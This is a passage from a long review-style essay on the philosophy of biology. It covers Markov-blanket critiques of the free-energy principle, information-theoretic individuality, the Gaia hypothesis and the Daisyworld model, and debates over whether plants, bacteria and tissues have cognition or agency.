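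In 2021 Vicente Raja and colleagues called the general problem "the Markov blanket trick". *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) summarises their argument that imposing a blanket after the fact lets a theorist redescribe any dynamics as inference, which makes the theory hard to falsify. In a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, Raja's group added that a blanket describes what passes through a cell's membrane but assumes that the membrane already exists, whereas a theory of living things should explain how the cell makes it.

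Critics also mention the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, because it too counts as minimising free energy. But the governor corrects errors, so it is a weak counterexample for anyone who accepts goals in the cybernetic sense. Thomas Parr, who works on the free-energy account, gives a better one. In a row of three beads joined by springs, the position of the middle bead is a blanket between the positions of the outer two, but there is little reason to call an outer bead an agent.

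The formula can also be too strict. Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl imagine someone who memorises a phone number and puts the paper in a box. The number is now both in the person's head and in the box, but not in anything the person is currently sensing or doing, so the present blanket does not make inside and outside independent. Memory, which basal cognition treats as a basic capacity, therefore tends to violate the blanket condition. They propose including the whole history of sensing and acting, which contains the moment when the person read the number.

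Defenders have replied in several ways. Maxwell Ramstead, one of Friston's collaborators, argues that the two kinds of blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings. He also argues that the theory, like others in physics, offers useful models without claiming they are literally true. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, prefer a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) instead places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", because an agent has to model its own boundary to work out what its actions cause.

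Ramstead's reply is sound but limited. It resembles Levin's view that talk of goals is a proposal for how to interact with a system, but accepting it means giving up the claim that we can use the mathematics to discover where agents are. The observer must first choose the variables, then show that the resulting model predicts or controls something better than rival models do.

Recent work has partly moved in that direction. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many of the criticisms to an earlier focus on fixed blankets, and develops a method for finding boundaries that move, change or disappear. This helps with organisms, which constantly exchange matter with their surroundings. It doesn't address the charge of permissiveness, because a method that finds more kinds of object will also find more that are not agents. The 2026 study of Gray–Scott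 spots, simulated chemical patterns that grow and divide, treats the blanket as a condition to test in a particular system instead of assuming it.

The two sides still disagree about how much follows from having a blanket. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* presents the free energy principle as explaining why anything that physically exists "looks as if" it infers the properties of its environment, and Friston and colleagues extend the mathematics "from rocks to rockstars". *A Matter of Time* (2026) keeps blankets as a way to redescribe systems already identified by other criteria, chiefly organisational closure, in which a network's processes produce and maintain one another. It denies that having a blanket makes something alive or an agent. This position is more defensible because even Friston's collaborators need something more than a blanket to exclude the clocks.

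### Counting minds in a partnership

In 2020 the philosopher Matthew Sims used the framework to ask how many minds there are in a symbiotic partnership. His example was the Hawaiian bobtail squid, which houses glowing bacteria called *Vibrio fischeri* in an organ on its underside. The squid feeds the bacteria, and at night their light hides its silhouette from predators below. The bacteria also trigger changes in the organ as it develops.

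Sims argued that when partners regulate each other closely enough, they form a larger cognitive system while remaining cognitive systems themselves. The squid, the bacteria and the whole they form would then all be cognitive systems. He proposed that being such a system is a matter of degree. He also suggested that nested minds seem strange partly because people think of individuals as things that reproduce as a unit.

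One could draw a Markov blanket around each bacterium, all the bacteria, the squid or the pair, so the case for treating the pair as an agent rests mainly on the requirement of mutual regulation. It is also unclear whether the pair has a goal of its own. The squid adjusts how much light leaves the organ to match the light from above, so camouflage could be the squid's goal, with the bacteria only supplying the light. A variable that only the pair as a whole regulates would be better evidence of a shared goal.

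### Individuality as information carried forward

A rival measure drops the blanket and looks at time. In 2020 David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute and colleagues proposed, in "The information theory of individuality", that an individual is something that carries information from its own past into its future. If *S*ₙ is the state of a system at one moment and *E*ₙ is the state of its environment, then

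*I*(*S*ₙ, *E*ₙ; *S*ₙ₊₁) = *I*(*S*ₙ; *S*ₙ₊₁) + *I*(*E*ₙ; *S*ₙ₊₁ | *S*ₙ)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The left side is everything that the system and its environment together reveal about the system's next state. The first term on the right is what the system's own state reveals, and the second is what the environment adds.

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish organisms, which carry much of the relevant information themselves, from colonies, which depend more on structure in their surroundings, and from systems that their environment drives almost entirely, such as a whirlpool. On this view, individuality is a matter of degree and needs no physical boundary, so their measure applies to scattered bees as well as packed cells. It also measures how much a system's future depends on the system itself, which a Markov blanket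 does not.

The result still depends on which variables the observer includes, and a system can persist without pursuing a goal. For example, an untouched light switch that is equally likely to be on or off preserves one bit of information perfectly over time, but it does not return to its earlier position if someone flips it.

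## Gaia and whether ecosystems can have goals

If the same account of agency applies at every level of organisation, it should also apply to the biosphere, which consists of all the organisms on Earth and the air, water and soil they interact with. In the early 1970s the British chemist James Lovelock and the American biologist Lynn Margulis proposed that the biosphere keeps the planet fit for life. They called this the Gaia hypothesis, after the Greek goddess of the Earth. The biosphere is a hard case for this scale-free account because it has no rivals or offspring, and researchers have no second biosphere to experiment on.

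### Weaker and stronger versions

Lovelock and Margulis (1974), in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, proposed a strong form of the hypothesis, in which life gained control of the planetary environment soon after life began, and conditions on most of the surface had always stayed the most favourable for it. Lovelock (1989), in *Geophysiology, the Science of Gaia*, claimed only that conditions stay tolerable for living things, and admitted that the early wording was sometimes poetic. New World Encyclopedia's *Gaia theory* uses "influential Gaia" for the much weaker claim that life strongly affects the air and the climate. Hardly anyone disputes this claim, but it doesn't imply a goal, since volcanoes also affect the air.

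Part of the evidence for Gaia in 1974 was chemical. Earth's air contains both methane and oxygen, which react with each other. Lovelock and Margulis calculated that the air has about 10²⁹ times as much methane as it would at chemical equilibrium, whereas the gases of Mars and Venus are close to equilibrium. Microbes clearly keep replacing the methane, but this isn't evidence that they regulate how much there is.

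The evidence from temperature is more relevant. Lovelock and Margulis wrote that the sun has brightened by 30 to 100% since life began, and modern estimates are near the bottom of that range. With today's atmosphere, the early Earth would have been below freezing on average, yet the rocks show it had liquid water. Lovelock and Margulis thought that organisms could not have kept the temperature steady just by blindly releasing a greenhouse gas, and that there also had to be "a system able to sense the trend" and oppose it.

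They then asked what each gas in the atmosphere was for. They inferred that methane must have an important purpose because microbes make it using up to 5% of the energy that photosynthesis captures. They also suggested that organisms make enough ammonia to keep rain near pH 8, which they called the optimum for life. Unpolluted rain is actually slightly acidic, with a pH of about 5.6, which life tolerates well enough.

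### Daisyworld

Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, showed one way organisms could regulate a planet's temperature without planning to. They modelled an imaginary planet, Daisyworld, whose only plants are black and white daisies. Albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, is 0.25 for black daisies, 0.5 for bare ground and 0.75 for white daisies. Black daisies therefore warm both themselves and the planet, and white daisies cool both.

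The share of the planet that each species covers, *α*, changes at the rate

d*α*/d*t* = *α*(*xβ* − *γ*)

where *x* is the share of bare ground, *γ* is the death rate (0.3) and *β* is the growth rate. Growth depends on the daisies' own temperature, *T*:

*β* = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − *T*)²

It is fastest at 22.5 °C and stops at 5 °C and 40 °C. The planet's mean temperature, *T*ₑ, is the one at which it radiates as much heat as it absorbs:

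*σ*(*T*ₑ + 273)⁴ = *SL*(1 − *A*)

where *A* is the planet's average albedo, *L* is the brightness of the sun, and *S* and *σ* are constants. Daisies with albedo *a* have the temperature

*T* = *T*ₑ + 20(*A* − *a*)

so black daisies are always 10 degrees warmer than white ones.

If both species are to survive in a steady state, they must grow at the same rate, because they have the same death rate and share the same bare ground. Since growth falls off equally on either side of 22.5 °C, the black daisies must be at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C, however bright the sun is. Only the areas they cover can change. Solving the equations for three levels of brightness gives these steady states:

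| Brightness (*L*) | Temperature without life | Black daisies | White daisies | Temperature with daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6 °C | 55% | 12% | 24.6 °C |
| 1.0 | 26.9 °C | 27% | 40% | 21.8 °C |
| 1.2 | 40.9 °C | 10% | 58% | 20.1 °C |

Suppose the sun suddenly brightens from 1.0 to 1.1. Before the daisies can respond, the planet warms from 21.8 °C to 29.0 °C, which puts the white daisies at 24.6 °C and the black ones at 34.6 °C. The growth rate is now 0.99 for white daisies and 0.52 for black ones. About 0.327 of the ground is bare, so the white daisies start to spread at 0.327 × 0.99 − 0.3, or about 2% per unit of time, while the black ones start to shrink at about 13%. The planet reflects more light and cools until it settles at 20.9 °C, slightly colder than before the sun brightened.

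Unlike a thermostat, Daisyworld has no stored target. Daisies grow best at 22.5 °C, but the planet drifts from above that temperature to below it as the sun brightens. Watson and Lovelock wrote that "no physically real reference temperature exists within the system". Daisyworld regulates its temperature because daisies grow more slowly when they are too hot or too cold. To show that this regulation didn't depend on a convenient choice of colours, Watson and Lovelock added white clouds over the black daisies, so that black daisies also cooled the planet. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still kept the temperature steadier than it would have been without life.

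Daisyworld therefore made planetary regulation more plausible but weakened the 1974 argument for a system that senses trends. A planet's temperature can stay fairly steady even if nothing on it measures that temperature or represents a better one.

### No rivals and no offspring

Natural selection explains why animals regulate their temperature well, since those that did it badly left fewer offspring. In 1981 the molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle objected that no such process could have adapted the biosphere, and Richard Dawkins made a similar objection in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). Dawkins argued that it would have required rival Gaias on other planets, most of which died because they regulated themselves badly. The successful ones would also have had to reproduce by spreading their life to new planets.

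Selection among the organisms on one planet doesn't solve the problem, because it favours whatever leaves more descendants, even if it eventually harms everything else. Dawkins imagined a plant that made oxygen for the good of the biosphere. A mutant that did not spend energy on this would soon replace it. Real plants release oxygen because it is a waste product of photosynthesis, and microbes make methane because they get energy from the process.

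Lenton (2025), in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, replies that the hypothesis never required organisms to make sacrifices. A waste gas can affect the growth of the organisms that release it, and so regulate its own level. But a waste gas could equally make conditions worse. Daisyworld avoids this difficulty because the colour that helps a daisy in the cold also warms the planet. As Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) note in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Doolittle complained that Daisyworld's regulation was "baked in". Lenton and Lovelock (2001) partly answered him by showing that mutation and natural selection could produce the regulation and extend its range. But most organisms do not affect their own surroundings and the whole planet in the same way.

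Despite this objection, the biosphere could still have a goal in the cybernetic sense, because thermostats have such goals and never evolved. But the objection removes the usual reason to expect a system's feedback to benefit that system.

### Selection by survival

Doolittle later changed his mind. In 2014 he argued that selection can work through survival alone. Suppose 1,000 planets have life, and half of their biospheres have a 90% chance of surviving each 100 million years while the other half have a 50% chance. After a billion years, about 174 of the sturdier biospheres would remain, and on average less than one of the others. Nearly all the survivors would be the sturdier kind, although none had reproduced. Doolittle added that a biosphere that lasts has more time to acquire other features that help it last. One such feature is the exchange of genes between unrelated bacteria, which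 probably evolved because it benefits viruses and other genetic parasites, but also helps microbes adapt after a catastrophe.

Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, accept that this would count as natural selection if there were many biospheres, but not if there is only one. If a coin lands heads once, we can't tell whether the coin is biased or the result was luck. Similarly, the survival of one biosphere doesn't show that its regulation saved it. Selection among many planets would explain why survivors tend to have good regulation, but not how Earth came to have it.

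Alternatively, the competitors could be inside the biosphere. In 2018 Doolittle and the philosopher S. Andrew Inkpen developed a theory they summed up as "it's the song, not the singer". In the nitrogen cycle, for example, some microbes turn nitrogen gas into ammonia, others turn ammonia into nitrate, and others turn nitrate back into gas. If one species dies out, another with the right genes can take over its step, so the cycle outlasts the microbes. Different versions of a cycle might then compete to persist.

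Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants*, simulated a competition between two ways of recycling the same nutrient. The by-products of one cycle changed the climate in a way that suppressed a species the other cycle needed, so the first cycle took over. The average amount of the nutrient then fell. This suggests that even if selection among cycles happens, it need not favor the cycle that is best for life as a whole.

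### Finding stability by trial and error

*Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* (Lenton, Daines and colleagues, 2018) describes a process called sequential selection, which needs only one planet. The paper compares it to a machine that W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, built in the late 1940s. When any of four variables left its permitted range, the machine rewired itself at random until all four stayed in range. Similarly, if a new kind of organism destabilises the climate, many species die out and the survivors form a new community. If that community is also unstable, it soon breaks down, and the process repeats until the planet reaches an arrangement that lasts.

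We should expect to see mostly long-lasting states even if a planet never gets better at finding them. Suppose that after each collapse the planet is equally likely to enter a state that lasts 100 million years or one that lasts a million. An observer at a random moment would find it in a long-lasting state about 99% of the time. Arthur and Nicholson (2023), in *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, studied simple models of this kind and found that the apparent improvement was a sampling effect. The system had a real tendency to improve only if it kept some memory of earlier states.

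Life does have a memory of this sort, because the survivors of a catastrophe carry many existing genes into the next community. Lenton describes the Tangled Nature model, a set of simulations in which communities with more species tend to become larger and harder to disrupt, so upheavals become rarer. In another simulation, the Flask model, microbes evolve to feed on one another's waste, which closes nutrient cycles. When researchers connected several simulated flasks, communities that improved their surroundings grew denser and spread into neighbouring flasks. Lenton and colleagues point out that this works only for conditions that vary from place to place, not for a gas that mixes through the whole atmosphere. Their review also describes a simulated greenhouse world that typically recovered stability 10 to 30 times before everything died.

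Hermida and Okasha deny that sequential selection is Darwinian. They compare it to music lessons, which explain how a particular child became musical, and Darwinian selection to an entrance exam, which explains why a class contains musical children. Arthur and Wilkinson reply that it doesn't matter whether a process is Darwinian if it explains the evidence. Meynell and Lopez similarly argue in *Gaia* that the Earth could be an organism without being the sort of individual that selection acts on.

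They are right that the label does not settle whether the biosphere regulates itself. Sequential selection is a bigger problem for the question of goals, because it often leads to a different stable state each time. A frog that escapes from a jar reaches the same air by a new route, whereas a biosphere that collapses and settles into a new climate has become stable without returning to an earlier state.

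### What Earth's history shows

The Earth scientist Toby Tyrrell made an extensive empirical case against Gaia in his 2013 book *On Gaia*. He accepted that life had transformed the atmosphere, but argued that conditions have not been especially favourable to life or especially stable. For instance, most organisms cannot use nitrogen gas, so plants and plankton often run short of nitrogen despite its abundance in the air. During the ice ages, falling carbon dioxide levels made the cooling worse. Where conditions do suit organisms, a simpler explanation is that the organisms have adapted to them. Tyrrell preferred the view that life and its environment shape each other with no general tendency toward stability.

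The 1974 claim that the oceans never froze also looks doubtful, since ice seems to have covered nearly the whole planet at least twice between about 720 and 635 million years ago. Lenton thinks the record since then is more encouraging, because background extinction rates have fallen and the carbon cycle seems to fluctuate less. But he admits it is hard to tell whether the biosphere has become more stable, partly because outside disturbances have changed too.

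Some events in Earth's history resemble perturbation tests. About 56 million years ago, a huge release of carbon warmed the Earth by roughly 5 °C, and the climate took more than 100,000 years to recover. Much of the recovery probably came from the weathering of rocks, in which carbon dioxide dissolves in rain, reacts with rock and eventually ends up on the sea floor. This happens faster in a warmer, wetter climate. Plants and microbes speed up weathering, but weathering would also cool a lifeless planet that had rain. Without a lifeless Earth for comparison, it is difficult to say how much life contributes to the regulation.

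Chance may have mattered as well. In 2020 Tyrrell simulated 100,000 planets with random climate feedbacks and ran each one 100 times. About 9% stayed habitable for three billion years in at least one run, but most of these did so in fewer than half of their runs. A planet like ours could therefore have survived through both helpful feedback and luck.

Other planets may eventually provide better evidence. As a star brightens, the region where a planet can have liquid water moves outward. Lenton predicts that if life helps keep planets cool, astronomers will find a surplus of inhabited planets near the inner edge of this region, or even closer to the star. Such a surplus would support the idea that life regulates planets, although it could also arise if life usually takes a very long time to begin.

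### Forests and pots of soil

Ecologists had a similar dispute about plant communities long before Gaia. In 1916 the American ecologist Frederic Clements described a plant community as an organism that is born, grows, matures and dies. If a fire destroys a forest, fast-growing plants move in, slower, more shade-tolerant ones replace them, and eventually the mature forest returns. Henry Gleason argued in 1917, and more fully in 1926, that a community is only a collection of plants that happened to arrive at the same place and can tolerate its conditions.

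Clements's forest seems to pass the perturbation test. But as with the flock of birds, the behaviour of the members may be enough to explain the recovery, since each species grows wherever the light and soil allow. Later evidence mostly favoured Gleason. In the 1950s Robert Whittaker surveyed plants on the slopes of the Great Smoky Mountains and found that species were distributed largely independently of one another, instead of in groups with shared boundaries. Some species do depend closely on others, but the parts of a forest generally depend on each other much less than the parts of an animal do.

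Ecosystems rarely have anything like offspring, but experimenters can create some. In 2000 William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias grew thale cress in pots containing different communities of soil microbes. In one line, they used soil from the pots with the largest plants to start the next set of pots. In another, they used soil from the pots with the smallest. Over 16 generations, the two lines diverged in plant size, although the results fluctuated a good deal. Selection also changed the acidity of small aquatic ecosystems.

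Later experiments suggest that the method can work but is unreliable. In 2015 Manuel Blouin and colleagues selected microbial communities for low carbon dioxide emissions over 21 generations, and estimated that 52% of the variation was heritable. According to Lenton and colleagues, such results do not seem to come only from selecting one species that controls the outcome. But in 2019 Robyn Wright and colleagues reported that timing strongly affected their success in selecting marine microbes that break down chitin, which is found in crustacean shells. If the researchers waited too long to start the next generation, microbes that relied on others to break down the chitin took over.

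These experiments counter the claim that selection can never act on whole ecosystems. They are weaker evidence that ecosystems have goals, because the experimenters chose the target and did the selecting. A better test would be to disturb the selected trait within one generation and see whether the ecosystem restores it better than an unselected ecosystem does.

### Planetary intelligence

In 2022 the astrophysicist Adam Frank, the planetary scientist David Grinspoon and the theoretical physicist Sara Walker went further and proposed that intelligence can be a property of a planet. They meant that a planet's inhabitants collectively acquire knowledge and use it in ways that become part of how the planet works. They described four stages. In an immature biosphere, life has little effect on the planet, while in a mature one it helps keep the planet habitable. In an immature technosphere, such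 as Earth's today, technology changes the planet in uncontrolled ways. A mature technosphere would sustain both itself and the biosphere.

Their proposal is broader than the Gaia hypothesis because it includes human institutions, which provide the clearest examples of goal pursuit on a planetary scale. After scientists discovered that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and the layer is slowly recovering. People measured a global quantity, compared it with the level they wanted and acted to reduce the difference. But it is more natural to attribute this goal to governments than to the planet. The evidence that the biosphere did anything similar before humans existed is the disputed evidence for Gaia.

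### Does the biosphere have a goal?

The biosphere has some of the marks of a goal-directed system. The climate has recovered from large disturbances, and nutrient cycles can continue when different microbes take over, reaching the same end by different means. No organism before humans sensed the global balance of carbon or nitrogen, so if anything regulated that balance, it was the whole system. *Resurrecting Gaia* also applies the free-energy principle to the biosphere, but a Markov blanket around the planet would not show that the planet has a goal.

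The goal would be much harder to identify. It can't be a particular temperature or mixture of gases, because Earth has had very different ones. The rise of oxygen, for example, poisoned many of the microbes alive at the time. If the goal is only that conditions remain tolerable for something, then any history in which something survived counts as a success, and the hypothesis predicts very little.

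The scale-free view doesn't require an agent at every level, so someone who holds it can decline to call the biosphere one. *Mind Everywhere* judges models of goals by the experiments they make possible. The Gaia hypothesis has inspired useful simulations and predictions about other planets, but these follow from feedback and don't depend on attributing a goal to the biosphere.

Rock weathering is a harder case for the view than Gaia is. If restoring a state through feedback is enough for a goal, then a lifeless planet with rain and volcanoes has a goal, and its cognitive light cone is far larger than any person's. Anyone who finds that absurd has to add another requirement for agency and apply it to flatworm tissue as well as to planets.

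## Whether adaptive control deserves the words cognition and agency

Rock weathering is self-correcting, but hardly anyone would say that it thinks. Some critics argue that bacteria, plants and flatworm tissue also regulate themselves, often in impressive ways, without thinking. They object that the scale-free view gets much of its appeal from stretching words such as "memory", "decision" and "agency" to cover this regulation.

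### Representations that can be false

The philosopher Fred Adams made one of the best-known objections of this kind in a 2018 paper on what he called the "cognition wars". As Chis-Ciure and Levin summarise it, he thinks real cognition requires internal representations that are about something, can be false, and present their object under a particular aspect. Oedipus, for example, wanted to marry Jocasta but not his mother, although they were the same woman.

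Adams compares a plant that folds its leaves in the cold to a garage door that stops closing when a sensor detects something in the way. Both use information, but he thinks neither has cognition. According to Segundo-Ortin and Calvo in *Are plants cognitive?*, Adams accepts scientists using cognitive words for plants as a metaphor but objects to them as a literal description.

Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that flatworms meet his conditions in a basic form. A worm with one head can have a voltage pattern that leads its fragments to grow two heads, so the pattern stands for an anatomy that the worm doesn't have. They add that the code is arbitrary, since a voltage means "head" only because cells respond to it by building one, and that tissues can misread such patterns.

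But a mismatch between the pattern and the body does not make the pattern false. If the pattern represents anything, it is more like a shopping list than an inventory, and a shopping list that includes eggs is not false because the kitchen has none. Similarly, a thermostat set to 25 degrees is not mistaken about a room at 20. An arbitrary code is also not enough to meet the condition about aspects. The tissue would have to treat the same anatomy differently depending on how it represented it, and the flatworm experiments do not show this.

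Some bacteria may come closer to making a mistake. They contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field, which in the northern hemisphere guides them down to the low-oxygen water where they thrive. A bar magnet can lure them up instead. In 1986 the philosopher Fred Dretske discussed whether such bacteria misrepresent anything. They do if their magnets represent the direction of low oxygen, but not if the magnets represent only the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacteria swim the same way in either case, so we can't tell which is true by watching them.

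Adams's conditions may also be too strict. Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, agrees with him that cognition requires states that are about something, but points out that cognitive scientists also study behaviour that doesn't depend on concepts or on anything that could be true or false. Sims proposes a continuum based on how far into the future a system's representations can guide its behaviour. It runs from chemical processes that prepare an organism for conditions it has not yet met to concepts that a person can use to think about absent things. He adds that even if every organism has some cognition, not everything an organism does is cognitive.

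This partly answers the worry that every living process would count as cognition, but it is hard to say where the continuum starts. When *E. coli* keeps swimming because the concentration of an attractant has been rising, its strategy works only if the concentration continues to rise. The cell may represent that future, or evolution may have produced a cell that acts as if it did. How far ahead an organism anticipates is also a strange measure of complexity, because a plant that prepares for dawn hours in advance would count as more complex than an animal that can plan only a few minutes ahead.

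### What plants can do

The philosopher Patricia Churchland wrote, "If you root yourself in the ground, you can afford to be stupid." Segundo-Ortin quotes the passage in *The Philosophy of Plant Cognition* as typical of the sceptics. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that plants do much more than respond to one stimulus at a time. In a 2008 experiment by Li and Zhang, for example, thale cress seedlings grew in ordinary jelly above a layer of salty jelly. Their roots grew straight down at first, then curved upward before they touched the salty layer.

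Pea plants seem to take risks when they need to. In 2016 Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh divided the roots of each pea plant between two pots, one with a constant supply of nutrients and one with a variable supply. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when its supply met their needs, but more in the variable pot when the constant supply was too low to survive on. A gambler who needs more money than a safe bet can win would make a similar choice.

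A much simpler process could produce the same pattern, though. Suppose that roots grow by 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10 units when the nutrient level is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. In poor soil, a constant level of 1 gives 1 unit of growth, while alternating between 0 and 2 gives an average of 2.5. In rich soil, a constant level of 3 gives 9 units, while alternating between 2 and 4 gives an average of 7.5. The plant would seem to take risks only when nutrients were scarce, even though each root responded only to its own soil.

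Segundo-Ortin and Calvo are also cautious about such cases. They accept that plants might handle their cues separately, with a high level of salt overriding gravity, and that this would weaken the comparison with animals. A plant that showed the XOR pattern, responding to either of two cues alone but not to both together, would be harder to explain this way. But a small network can produce that pattern, so the result would rule out the simplest rules without showing that the plant thinks.

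The two sides also disagree about *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow. During the night its leaves turn to face where the sun will rise, and they keep doing so for several days when they cannot track the sun. Adams agrees that anticipation is a sign of cognition, but says it requires representations of the future, which he doubts a mallow has. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo object that he is confusing the ability with its explanation, since whether a plant anticipates the dawn is a separate question from how it does so. Some theories of cognition also do without representations.

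Adams's opponents are right that an experimenter can establish anticipation without knowing the mechanism. But if anticipation alone proves cognition, an alarm clock has cognition too, because it is set in advance to ring in the morning. Adams can exclude the clock by looking at its mechanism, while his opponents need another criterion, such as requiring that the system learn when to expect the event.

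### Functions and family trees

Carrie Figdor, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, starts from how biologists compare body parts. A human canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk look different and have different functions, but biologists count them as the same "character", a trait that different species can inherit from a common ancestor in modified form. Sharing a function does not make two traits the same character. Bees and bats both use their wings to fly, but those wings evolved separately.

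Figdor (2022), in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, argues that researchers should treat cognitive abilities in the same way. Basal cognition researchers often define an ability by what it does, such as defining anticipation as the capacity to predict what is likely to happen next from an early stimulus. Figdor calls this use of functional definitions "freewheeling", because bacteria, plants and people could all fit the definition without sharing an ability in the evolutionary sense. She points out that behaviour evolves together with the structures that produce it, so it would be surprising if basic cognitive abilities stayed the same as single cells evolved into complex bodies.

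Shared molecules don't settle the matter either. Flies and mammals inherited the gene *Pax-6* from a common ancestor, and it has a key role in eye development in both, yet Figdor notes that their eyes are not the same character. Similarly, bacteria and neurons could have inherited related ion channels even if electrical signalling between cells evolved separately in each. In *Individuating Cognitive Characters*, Figdor (2024) applies her approach to praying mantises, which judge depth by comparing the views from their two eyes, as people do, and to signalling between plant cells.

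Figdor leaves open the possibility of basal cognition. All living things could have inherited a basic set of cognitive abilities from their last common ancestor, but biologists would need evidence for this beyond matching definitions. She suggests that they could instead work backwards from animals whose abilities they understand better. They might then find that cognition arose only during or after the Cambrian explosion, over 500 million years ago, when most major animal groups appeared.

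Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that applying a cognitive term to a system makes a claim about which tools work on it, and that experiments can test this claim whatever the system's ancestry. An aircraft engineer can compare the wings of bees, bats and aeroplanes without caring how they are related. This reply works well for TAME, which is meant to cover robots as well as organisms. It is less useful to anyone who uses bacteria to explain how human cognition evolved, because that project depends on ancestry. In *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, Figdor (2024) accepts both approaches and treats human, cybernetic and evolutionary ideas of cognition as the bases of separate, valid research programmes.

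### Does agency explain anything?

James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, and Richard Gawne object to "agency" as well as "cognition". Their paper *Biological agency* (2025) argues that natural selection explains why organisms behave in ways that help them survive and reproduce, while mechanisms explain how they do it. They think agency explains nothing further, except for the goals of people and perhaps some other animals with complex brains. In their view, the word otherwise either renames adaptation and flexible behaviour or brings in a human idea of choice that cannot be tested on a bacterium.

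Critics of applying the word "agency" to tissues give the example of a healing wound. A biologist can block a signalling molecule and see whether the wound still closes, but cannot remove the tissue's agency while leaving everything else in place. Saying that the tissue aims to heal also doesn't predict when healing will go wrong.

DiFrisco and Gawne add that it is arbitrary to attribute goals to an organism other than those selection favoured. They ask whether a stem cell that dies instead of specialising has failed to reach its goal, or whether dying was the goal. Animals reach death from many starting points, but nobody thinks death is their goal.

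The example of death is a good objection to using persistence and plasticity alone to identify goals. It is weaker against the cybernetic sense of "goal", because a body tends to repair damage that would hasten death and does not usually work to undo whatever postpones it. An experimenter could also block a stem cell's usual route to specialising and see whether it takes another. Experimenters can therefore test claims about goals without asking the system about its mental states or knowing its evolutionary history, as they can with a thermostat.

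They also reject the argument that agency must come in degrees because it evolved gradually. Flight evolved gradually too, but it would not be useful to say that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little. That is true, though one might say that a gliding animal can fly a little. Whether bacteria are more like the wingless ancestors or the gliders depends on the kind of agency. Bacteria correct errors, which is all the cybernetic sense of agency requires, but there is no good evidence that they have beliefs or deliberate.

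DiFrisco and Gawne set aside some less demanding definitions of agency, including one from AI research that covers thermostats. They argue mainly against the claim that organisms direct themselves in ways that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They cite Levin among the writers they criticise, but he accepts that mechanisms carry out everything a tissue does. Their best argument against him is that talk of goals adds nothing to a description of those mechanisms.

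In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball says it is a category error to treat agency as a rival to biologists' explanations, because agency is something for them to explain. Photosynthesis, for example, consists entirely of molecular events, but biologists still find the concept useful. Natural selection may explain why foxes chase hares, but it does not predict which way a particular hare will turn. Ball thinks a theory of agency could identify what such decisions have in common across species. He concedes that some writers have claimed too much for agency, and that it is fair to ask how anyone can identify a goal that a system never reaches.

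Ball is right that explaining something does not make it unreal. But unlike photosynthesis, agency does not yet have an agreed definition, and laboratories cannot yet measure how much of it a system has. DiFrisco and Gawne also leave predicting the hare's turns to the study of its nervous system and surroundings, rather than relying on natural selection.

Sonia Sultan, a biologist at Wesleyan University, says DiFrisco and Gawne misunderstood her work, which they criticise. She told Quanta Magazine, for its July 2026 essay *Is Life Just Different?*, that agency as she understands it results from natural processes and involves no conscious desire. In 2022 she and two colleagues argued that the concept helps fill gaps in gene-focused accounts of how traits develop, are inherited and first arise. Her position answers the suspicion of mysticism, but does not settle what the word "agency" adds.

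The philosopher Samir Okasha told the magazine that "agency" often seems to be a fancy synonym for an organism's ability to respond differently in different conditions. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell is more sympathetic to the concept. He thinks all living things can act for reasons of their own, and he is wary of definitions that sort everything into agents and non-agents. But he agrees that researchers need to show what the concept adds and develop a proper theory of agency before it can be useful in science. According to the essay, nothing like such a theory exists yet, but there is reason for cautious optimism about one.

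### Did the words lead to the discoveries?

Levin's main defence of cognitive language is that it is useful. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that its use should depend on whether it leads to new discoveries and abilities better than conventional descriptions do. The history of some well-known experiments provides a rough test of whether it does.

| Finding | What cognitive language could contribute | Another way to reach it |
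|---|---|---|
| Slime moulds used to quinine still avoid caffeine | A standard test for habituation, which uses a second stimulus | Checking whether tolerance to one chemical extends to another |
| Flatworms that look normal can have fragments that grow two heads | The idea of a memory that does not yet show | Looking for delayed effects of a drug |
| Decoy nests do not change ant colonies' choices | The idea that a colony chooses, and so might make a shopper's mistake | None that is obvious |

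All of these findings can be stated without cognitive language, and researchers could plausibly have come up with the first two experiments another way. The decoy test is the best case for Levin, because it is hard to see why anyone would offer a colony a useless third nest without thinking of the colony as choosing. But the researchers could borrow this idea from the study of human choices without believing that a colony has a mind.

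An idea can also be fruitful without being literally true. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) notes that evolutionary biologists have learned much by treating a gene as an agent trying to maximise its copies, although a gene cannot even maintain itself on its own. Goal language has also misled biologists. They once thought that the role of worker bees was to serve the queen, and so missed how much the workers control her. In the 1960s, some explained animal behaviour as for the good of the species and overlooked how selection acts on individuals.

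A fair assessment of the benefits therefore has to include failed predictions, though some of these are useful. For example, Levin's idea of cancer as a shrunken self led to a wrong prediction about gap junctions in tadpoles, but the unexpected result prompted the researchers to investigate connections between the left and right sides.

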